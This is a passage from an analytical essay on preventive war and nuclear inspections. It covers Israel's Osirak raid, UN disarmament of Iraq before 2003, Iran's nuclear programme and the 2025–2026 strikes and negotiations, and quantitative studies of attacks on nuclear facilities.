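Israel had been worried about Iraq's nuclear plans since 1974, and in 1975 Saddam said publicly that buying the reactors was a first step towards an Arab atomic bomb. In April 1979 Israeli agents blew up the reactor cores in a French factory. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, had reasons to act quickly. Bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and he faced an election that he might lose to a more cautious opponent. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes.

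Many officials came to see the raid as a model. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, credited it with delaying Iraq's programme by up to fifteen years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in 1991, thanked the pilots for making the war over Kuwait easier.

Evidence from Iraq suggests that the Osirak raid led Saddam to expand his nuclear weapons effort. Three months after the raid, he brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The raid can't account for all of this growth, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran.

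Iraq also gave up on the French reactor and tried to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It worked on several methods at once, and by August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995.

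Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Reiter thinks the programme was older and dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979. But his source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accused of exaggerating. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises Braut-Hegghammer's findings, describes the work before the raid as drifting.

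Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence of the raid, which is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. But Reiter thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by then even without the raid. The reactor was unlikely to supply the plutonium, and Iraqi scientists had yet to solve several bomb design problems that would have delayed them whichever material they used.

The raid also made Iraq's programme harder to see. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty by arguing that Iraq could deceive its enemies better as a member. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared sites and finding them in order. When the air war began in 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found about twenty. Iraq might well have hidden its programme eventually even without the raid. But Israel had destroyed a reactor that France could have stopped by withholding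 fuel, and Israeli intelligence didn't begin to hear about the programme that replaced it until 1989.

### Disarmament without witnesses

Resolution 687, which the Security Council passed in April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors could go anywhere. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with the rest. In an Oxford lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) compared these terms to the Versailles limits on Germany.

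The Allies had struggled to punish German breaches, but the Security Council could punish Iraq by keeping the sanctions it had already imposed over Kuwait, which prevented Iraq from selling its oil. The Council could lift them once Iraq had disarmed, but this was not automatic, and the United States and Britain could each veto it.

Iraqi scientists advised declaring everything at once, but Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, decided to declare only what outsiders already knew. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85, and it declared no biological weapons at all. Within weeks, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment usable only in a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered the Iraqis an excuse by suggesting that they might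 have misread the resolution. They rejected it and kept denying that they had a programme, then admitted to it a few days later.

That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had hidden, and many of the records. This was real disarmament, but it breached the resolution, which required inspectors to supervise the destruction. Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they revealed more weapons. They began to admit to the destruction in March 1992, and by then much of it was impossible to verify. According to UNSCOM's accounts, as reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq said it had destroyed 29,662 chemical and biological munitions on its own. Inspectors accepted the destruction of about 13,660. They could not confirm that Iraq had melted down another 15,900, which were empty, and about 100 that had held biological agents remained unaccounted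 for.

The CIA concluded in October 1991 that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its future options open, and less from fear of revealing past offences. This was reasonable at the time. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), reports that Saddam's first instinct after the Gulf War was to restart the centrifuge work. Saddam soon changed his mind, but the CIA didn't seriously revisit its judgement.

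Meanwhile, by its own account, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of weapons and facilities including 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and an entire biological weapons plant. The IAEA dismantled what was left of the nuclear programme. According to Braut-Hegghammer, UN inspectors privately told Washington and London as early as 1992 that Iraq's forbidden weapons no longer threatened the region and that the only remaining task was to account for them.

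### Kamel's defection and the end of inspections

In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but claimed it had never put them into weapons. On 7 August, Kamel fled to Jordan after a family quarrel and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. He revealed that Iraq had filled missile warheads with biological agents and had hurriedly tried to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. The Iraqi government did not know how much he would say, so it gave up the documents it had been hiding. Officials piled boxes of them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

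A CIA review in 2004 concluded that Iraq's disclosures after Kamel's defection had been a genuine attempt to come clean, and that large-scale concealment ended in 1995. At the time, the disclosures persuaded Western governments that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that told the truth only when caught. Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons. Vice President Cheney did not mention that in 2002 when he cited the affair as proof that defectors often revealed more than inspections did. Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996, and his relatives killed him within days.

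Iraq's incentive to cooperate was also disappearing. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers, "I have given them everything", and he thought he had received nothing in return. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it admitted inspectors.

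Iraq stopped cooperating with UN inspectors in August 1998, backed down in November under threat of attack, and then obstructed them again. The UN withdrew the inspectors that December because American and British bombing was about to begin, though people often say that Saddam expelled them. The bombing lasted four nights and ended inspections in Iraq for almost four years.

### The cheater's dilemma

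*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a problem Iraq had created for itself. Admitting to more past breaches gave sceptics a new reason to keep the sanctions, but continued denial did not get them lifted either. In 1995 Kamel argued to Saddam that Iraq should stay silent because it had hidden its biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, and confessing to one would lead inspectors to reopen the other.

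An honest admission can harm the state that makes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enforcing party sees a 30% chance that the limited party still has hidden weapons. It expects 60% of states with hidden weapons to be forced into a new admission about the past this year, but only 20% of states that have really disarmed. An admission then raises its suspicion from 30% to 56%. If it thought disarmed states had as many embarrassing secrets as cheats, an admission would not change its suspicion. Iraq had disarmed but had many such secrets, including tests of biological weapons on political prisoners, and its officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

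Iraq was also bad at carrying out its own decisions. Once Saddam had decided to cooperate, ministers spent hours pleading with officials who did not believe the order was sincere. Some scientists hid documents in their gardens to sell later or offer to the next government. Some of Saddam's senior colleagues did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no forbidden weapons. Pauly thinks this account puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because Washington gave Iraq so little reason to expect that honesty would help.

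A rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Inspectors suggested this in 1992, and American investigators suggested it again after the war. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the captured records. It is also hard to reconcile with Iraq constantly insisting in public that it had disarmed, though Saddam may have been glad if Iran didn't believe this.

### The inspectors return

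By the autumn of 2002, Western governments had gone almost four years without inspectors in Iraq, and their suspicion had grown, much as Bas and Coe's model predicts. In an October estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. The captured records suggest that Iraq was doing little weapons work. Some Iraqi scientists proposed new work in these years, but their superiors refused because it would violate UN resolutions.

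In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to disclose everything and readmit inspectors. Iraq had no new weapons to disclose. It produced thousands of pages, mostly about its old programmes, and its officials removed some details they had previously declared because accusers might read them as violations. Inspectors and governments took the gaps as more concealment, and they interpreted orders to guards not to mention nerve gas the same way. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the orders were meant to avoid giving anyone an excuse for war, but Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented an intercepted order of this kind to the Council as evidence of guilt.

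UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, led by Blix, visited about 400 sites in less than four months of inspections. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about thirty kilometres and supervised the destruction of about 65 of them, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. It also found a few empty chemical munitions. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. But UNMOVIC still had about 100 open questions from earlier years, which it sorted into 29 groups. Blix told the Council that settling the main ones would take months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

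The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons the same year and had not resumed making them. The group found a few old chemical shells but no stockpile. It believed that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan for this. An annex to its report describes an Iraqi record listing the serial numbers of all 819 Scud missiles the country had received from the Soviet Union. Iraq had apparently never shown this record to the UN, although it might have helped to settle a question that UNSCOM had pursued for years.

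### Three explanations of the war

Debs and Monteiro treat the invasion as an example of what they call mistaken preventive war. In their view, the United States feared a nuclear Iraq, could not be sure of detecting a secret programme in time, and expected a war to be a far smaller burden than deterring Saddam once he had a bomb. The attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing, because they reduced American leaders' trust in their intelligence agencies and their tolerance for small risks. North Korea had a real nuclear programme, but it could bombard South Korea with conventional weapons, so attacking it would have been much more destructive. If this is right, Iraq became the target partly because it was weak. Its lack of chemical weapons probably wasn't the weakness that mattered, because the invaders expected to face such weapons and carried protective suits.

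In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) argues that the governments in Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves and ignored information they could have obtained. He adds that the usual bargaining theory leaves out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a conquered country. Replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog The Duck of Minerva, he asked where the uncertainty in their model was in 2003, when almost everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons.

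Lake's objection is serious because, in Debs and Monteiro's model, an enforcing party that has detected nothing knows it may be about to attack an innocent state, while American leaders thought they knew Iraq was guilty. Debs and Monteiro can reply that a government as frightened as the American one would have attacked even if it had been much less sure. But their argument depends on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear evidence was the weakest part of the American case by March 2003. A writer in the Washington Monthly also objected that their theory does not explain why the United States planned from the outset to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy.

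Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to illustrate their trade-off, in which inspections that reassure the enforcing party also expose the limited party. The trade-off fits 1996 to 1998 well. After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM investigated how Iraq had hidden its weapons, which led it to the palaces and security services that kept Saddam alive and in power. The analyst William Arkin later found that 49 of the 100 targets of the December 1998 bombing were parts of the regime itself, including palaces and secret police, and only 13 were connected with forbidden weapons or missiles. Saddam therefore had good reason to fear what inspectors would see. The trade-off explains less about 2003, because by then Iraq was letting inspectors into the palaces and the United States attacked anyway.

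### Whether more time would have helped

More inspections could have changed the mind of a government that was nearly certain Iraq had hidden weapons but was open to evidence. Suppose the government starts out 99% sure, and each round of inspections has an 80% chance of finding the weapons if they exist. If each round can find what the others missed, the government's confidence falls to 95% after one clean report, 80% after two and 44% after three. Three rounds at Blix's pace might have taken until the end of 2003.

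Debs and Monteiro describe an administration that had stopped reasoning this way. They link the invasion to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, under which the United States should treat even a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty. If a 1% chance of a breach is enough to justify war, ordinary inspections can't prevent war, because some suspicion will always remain about places the inspectors cannot find.

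The military timetable also discouraged delay. The Pentagon told the White House in early 2003 that it could not keep the invasion force ready through the summer heat. Those forces had made the threat believable and helped get the inspectors back into Iraq, but the pressure to use them before summer left the inspectors less time to work. Rotating the troops would have allowed more time and, though expensive, would have cost much less than the war.

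All this assumes that the United States invaded because of Iraq's weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, divides historians into a security school, which emphasises fear of Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which emphasises preserving American dominance and spreading democracy. There is good evidence that President George W. Bush feared the weapons. Pauly also quotes him wondering in February 2002 whether Saddam might change if he expected to be overthrown. But in July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told a senior diplomat that the president had made up his mind.

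The final American ultimatum, on 17 March 2003, gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. It offered him no way to stay in power by disarming, and Bush had said privately that month that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. Fear of the weapons may have made removing him seem urgent, but once Bush had decided to remove him, a clean report from Blix could no longer prevent the war.

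Clean inspection reports might still have mattered in London, where the House of Commons approved the war on 18 March by 412 votes to 149. A few more months of them could have kept Britain, the main American ally, and its roughly 46,000 troops out of the war. But a week before the vote, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had said publicly that the United States could go ahead without the British.

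## Iran from the 2015 nuclear deal to the war of 2026

Unlike Iraq, which had destroyed its weapons before the United States invaded to remove them, Iran did have enriched uranium, and until June 2025 inspectors knew how much. Iran kept to a strict limit from 2016 to 2019, and nobody bombed its nuclear sites in those years. The limit had long since collapsed when Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

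### The limits and the year they were meant to buy

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its main purpose was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated this breakout time at two or three months. Breakout time covers only producing the uranium, and building a working weapon would take longer.

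Uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, 3% to 5% of most power-reactor fuel and about 90% of the uranium in a bomb. The main limits ran from January 2016:

| What the deal limited | Level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of an early design | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium) | 15 years |
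| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge production | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

The year follows roughly from these numbers. Turning natural uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and 5,060 of the old centrifuges could do slightly less than that much in a year. The permitted stockpile would have saved some of this work, but it was only about a quarter of what one bomb needs.

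To meet the limits, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. In return, the other powers lifted their nuclear sanctions. The deal also answered Iklé's question about what would follow detection by letting a Western power restore United Nations sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto.

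### Compliance, withdrawal and escalation

Until the United States left the deal in May 2018, the IAEA's regular reports found Iran within its limits on enrichment and stockpile. Iran twice exceeded a separate limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, but by less than a tonne each time. In January 2019 the CIA's director, Gina Haspel, told the Senate that Iran was still technically in compliance.

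Iran had been less honest about its past. In early 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of its earlier work on bomb design, most of it from before 2004, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. These discoveries showed that Iran had kept the knowledge it would need to build a weapon, which no treaty limit could remove, but they did not show that it was exceeding the deal's limits.

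President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal because its limits would expire and because it did not cover Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. He then restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment, arguing that the deal let it reduce its commitments if the other side stopped meeting its own.

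Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021, weeks after the assassination of its leading nuclear weapons scientist, which it blamed on Israel. In February it ended the extra access the deal gave inspectors. In April it began enriching to 60%, days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2022 it removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras.

President Joe Biden tried to restore the deal, but the talks failed. One obstacle was that Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, and Biden could not give one. This was a commitment problem on the enforcing party's side, as in Spaniel's model.

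By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The IAEA considers about 42 kg at 60% enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce weapons-grade material for the first bomb.

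### The attack of June 2025

American agencies did not think Iran was using this material to build a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that no other state without nuclear weapons had held such a stockpile. Israel said it had evidence of recent Iranian progress on weapon components, but did not publish enough for outsiders to judge. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the fighting that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

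On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained the uranium at the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days later.

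The United States joined on 22 June, dropping 14 very heavy bombs on Fordow and Natanz and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire took hold two days later. Trump declared the programme obliterated. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that the strikes had delayed it by only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Reuters describes Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, but nobody has publicly accounted for the uranium enriched to 60%. After the strikes, Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites, and the UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

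### War, memorandum and stalemate

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, once more during negotiations, and killed Khamenei at the outset. Trump has long insisted that the purpose was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But according to Ynet's *The US-Iran battle of attrition*, he originally named three aims: to help Iranians topple their government, to damage Iran's missile forces and to stop it from getting the bomb.

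By the start of the 2026 war, the IAEA had not seen the bombed sites or the uranium for eight months, so it could not determine whether Iran had diverted the uranium to weapons.

The war killed thousands of people, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear facilities. *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, an American group that supported the 2015 deal, judges that these strikes did not fundamentally change the state of Iran's nuclear programme.

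Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out its terms. Both sides promised to end all military operations permanently. Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed, as a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions. The two sides left the future of enrichment to a final deal, which they were to reach within 60 days.

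Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the memorandum did not bind Israel, and he kept demanding that Iran give up its whole programme. Iran therefore faced two states enforcing different terms, and satisfying Washington would not have made it safe from Israel.

The memorandum broke down over shipping. According to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026), an Associated Press report, Iran began firing within about a week on ships using a route along the coast of Oman that the US military oversaw and that bypassed Iranian control. The United States responded with air strikes, cancelled its waivers for Iranian oil sales and restored its blockade of Iran's ports. The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* gives Iran's version, that the United States broke the agreement first by opening the route. The deadline passed on 17 August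 with no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun, so the episode cannot show whether Iran would have kept to a new nuclear limit.

Trump then turned to what he called economic warfare. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any action by the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

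By early December the two sides were still deadlocked. An American official said that no direct or serious talks were taking place, and Trump had put off deciding his next steps until the new year, according to an Axios report relayed in Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*. On 4 December Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to talk but complained that the United States had attacked it three times during negotiations, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Two of those attacks were in June 2025 and February 2026. The third may be the strikes after the memorandum, but by then each side was accusing the other of breaking the truce.

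### Facts still in dispute

- *Where the 60% uranium is.* Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a widespread impression that it was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In November the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels there. No inspector has seen the uranium since the first attack.
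- *Where the undeclared-until-2025 Isfahan plant is.* Some diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition were unknown.
- *Whether Iran is rebuilding.* The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) sees no concerted effort to rebuild. Trump has threatened to bomb a site under construction near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain.
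- *When the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance.* The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the date as 12 June 2025, while the Arms Control Association gives June 2026 and attributes the finding to Iran's refusal of access after the attacks. The board passed resolutions on Iran in both months. The earlier date is important because it means that Iran was already in breach of its safeguards agreement when Israel attacked.
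- *Whether the war is over.* The Arms Control Association treats it as having ended in June, but Bloomberg still called it ongoing in November. On 17 November American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, a US military official told JNS, in *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

### The case for attacking

Supporters of the attacks argue that the 2015 limits would have expired anyway, and the table of limits supports this. President Barack Obama, whose government negotiated the deal, acknowledged in 2015 that by about its thirteenth year, advanced centrifuges could shrink the breakout time almost to zero.

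But this is a poor reason for leaving the deal in 2018. The cap on centrifuges had more than seven years left, and the caps on enrichment and stockpile had more than twelve. As in the earlier example of a ten-year freeze, there was little reason to act until shortly before the caps expired. Leaving early gave up those years, and the danger critics expected around 2030 arrived by about 2022.

Defenders of the withdrawal can reply that sanctions relief was paying for Iran's missiles and allies, and that pressure might have produced a stricter deal, though it had not done so by 2025. Davenport notes that in June 2026 Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment. That would be stricter than the 2015 deal, but it would also expire.

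The argument that Iran had no civilian need to enrich uranium is much stronger for enrichment to 60% than to 3.67%. Iran's only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%. Enriching to a low level could have prepared Iran to make its own reactor fuel, though buying it was cheaper. Iran has at times cited medical isotopes and ship propulsion, but neither required hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

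Iran's lack of a civilian use for the uranium does not prove that it had decided to build a bomb. It took its largest steps in enrichment soon after an assassination and an act of sabotage, and it could have wanted the stockpile as something to trade. But a stockpile meant for bargaining looks the same as one meant for a bomb. With breakout time under a week, even daily inspections would have left almost no time to respond before Iran had enough material for a bomb. Israel would then have had to find the remaining work on the weapon, which is much easier to hide than enrichment.

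One possible benefit of the strikes was delay. They halted Iran's known enrichment, and Iran had not tested a bomb by December 2026. How much credit the strikes deserve depends on what Iran would have done without them, and American intelligence had found no Iranian decision to build a bomb. The delay is also fragile, because one bomb needs less than a tenth of Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium. Strikes that destroyed nine-tenths of the stockpile would still have left enough. The attackers went back to war after eight months, and in November 2026 Trump said he would bomb Iran again because it was "the only answer" in the long term. By comparison, the 2015 deal spent three and a half years keeping Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, without a war.

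### The case against attacking

Critics reply that the deal was working until the United States abandoned it. The record supports them on the nuclear limits, though three and a half years is a short test of restrictions meant to last ten or fifteen years. It is harder to show that the deal prevented a war. Israeli leaders seriously considered bombing Iran between 2010 and 2012, and the danger receded while the deal was in force, but they had also held back before the deal.

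The collapse of the deal and the attacks did different kinds of harm to what outsiders could know:

| | Early 2018 | Early June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | No known enrichment |
| Enriched uranium | Under 203 kg | 440.9 kg at 60%, plus 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | Unverified |
| Time to material for one bomb | About a year | Probably under a week | Unknown |
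| Inspection | Full access under the deal | Near-daily visits, but reduced access | None at the bombed sites |

Iran itself limited what inspectors could see when it withdrew their extra access in 2021. But they could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there until the day Israel attacked. The bombing made what remained of the programme harder to monitor, as had happened after the Osirak raid.

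The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that Iran could readmit inspectors immediately, since Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has found no technical obstacle to access. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, though the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) also quotes its commitment to resume its safeguards duties when conditions allow. Iran, China and Russia demanded credible assurances that neither attacks nor threats would recur, in a joint statement reproduced in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* by Al-Manar, an outlet run by the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah.

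Iran also says it fears that inspectors' data will help its enemies choose targets. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an openly partisan Iranian account, sets out this complaint at length. The fear is not absurd, though it is convenient for a government with something to hide. The State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran argued that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe here, because disclosing the uranium's location would reassure the IAEA but would also give a bomber the information needed to strike it.

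The critics' broadest claim is that other states will learn that compliance does not protect them. So far this is mostly a prediction, and Iran is an imperfect example. It was complying when the United States restored sanctions but was far above the deal's limits when Israel attacked. A government studying the case might conclude that compliance does not secure the promised benefits, and that the most dangerous position is to be close to a bomb without having one. It could respond by staying far from a bomb or by building one faster and in secret. One case cannot show which response will be more common.

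### Whether Iran will leave the treaty

Iran is debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 28 March 2026, a month into the war, a member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw. The treaty lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, provided it gives three months' notice and describes those events (Flatoff, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). The bill would have to pass parliament and then the Guardian Council, which can veto it. Iran nonetheless submitted five working papers to the treaty's review conference that spring, which suggests it still saw some use in membership.

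In September, lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to parliament's Presiding Board, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, a Romanian report from Gândul, says that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, has called withdrawal necessary to create a real deterrent, and that some members of parliament want nuclear weapons outright. The Gândul report deserves some caution because it gives two men the same office.

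On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security commission, said parliament would urgently pass the law to leave the NPT once the state decided to withdraw. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes him describing withdrawal as a decision for the state as a whole. The leadership had not made that decision, and parliament has threatened withdrawal for years.

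Only North Korea has ever left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Leaving would free Iran from the duty to accept safeguards, which it is not fully carrying out anyway, but would probably reduce its diplomatic support. Iran would also have to give three months' notice, which could tempt its enemies to attack before the last legal limit on its programme expired. Iran may therefore gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving.

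## Statistical studies and experiments

Carthage, Iraq and Iran are well-known cases because they were attacked. To learn how often fear of a rival's growing power leads to an attack, researchers also have to count cases in which it did not, such as India's decision in the 1980s not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta.

### Counting wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found three pre-emptive wars among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

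Preventive wars are hard to count because the researcher has to judge whether fear of the future was a main reason for the war. Depending on the coding rules, between 19% and 33% of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon were pre-emptive or preventive. If Reiter is right that pre-emptive wars are rare, most of these were presumably preventive.

A list of wars can't show whether power shifts make war more likely, because it leaves out the shifts that ended peacefully. Douglas Lemke looked for this effect in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) and found little evidence of it. But a successful preventive war stops the rival's expected growth, so a study that measures growth afterwards records a war without a power shift.

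Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to avoid this problem in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) by using forecasts of each state's strength. They found that war was more likely when the expected shift in power was larger. This is closer to what Fearon's theory predicts, although leaders act on their own forecasts, which may differ considerably from a researcher's.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

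Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. This question is narrower and closer to treaty limits. They collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000. Past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and divergent foreign policies made attacks or serious consideration of them more likely.

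The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Chance alone would rarely produce such an estimate, but it does not translate directly into a probability of attack. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same numbers, which rules out a slip in the calculation but not a problem with the data.

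The cases are few and varied. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks, most of them during wars that had already begun for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied Germany, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Attacks that states considered but did not carry out are more informative about prevention. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta in Pakistan, but India called it off at the last minute.

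Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Osirak and Syria. They presumably treated the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing war. That is defensible, but counting them as peacetime attacks would double the total.

They also judged that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. Both countries attacked Iran in 2025. The attacks count more against their forecast than against their statistical finding, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024 and so had a history of violence by then. But the finding is less useful for prediction if the violence begins only a year before the attack, because it may be an early stage of the same conflict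 and not a separate cause.

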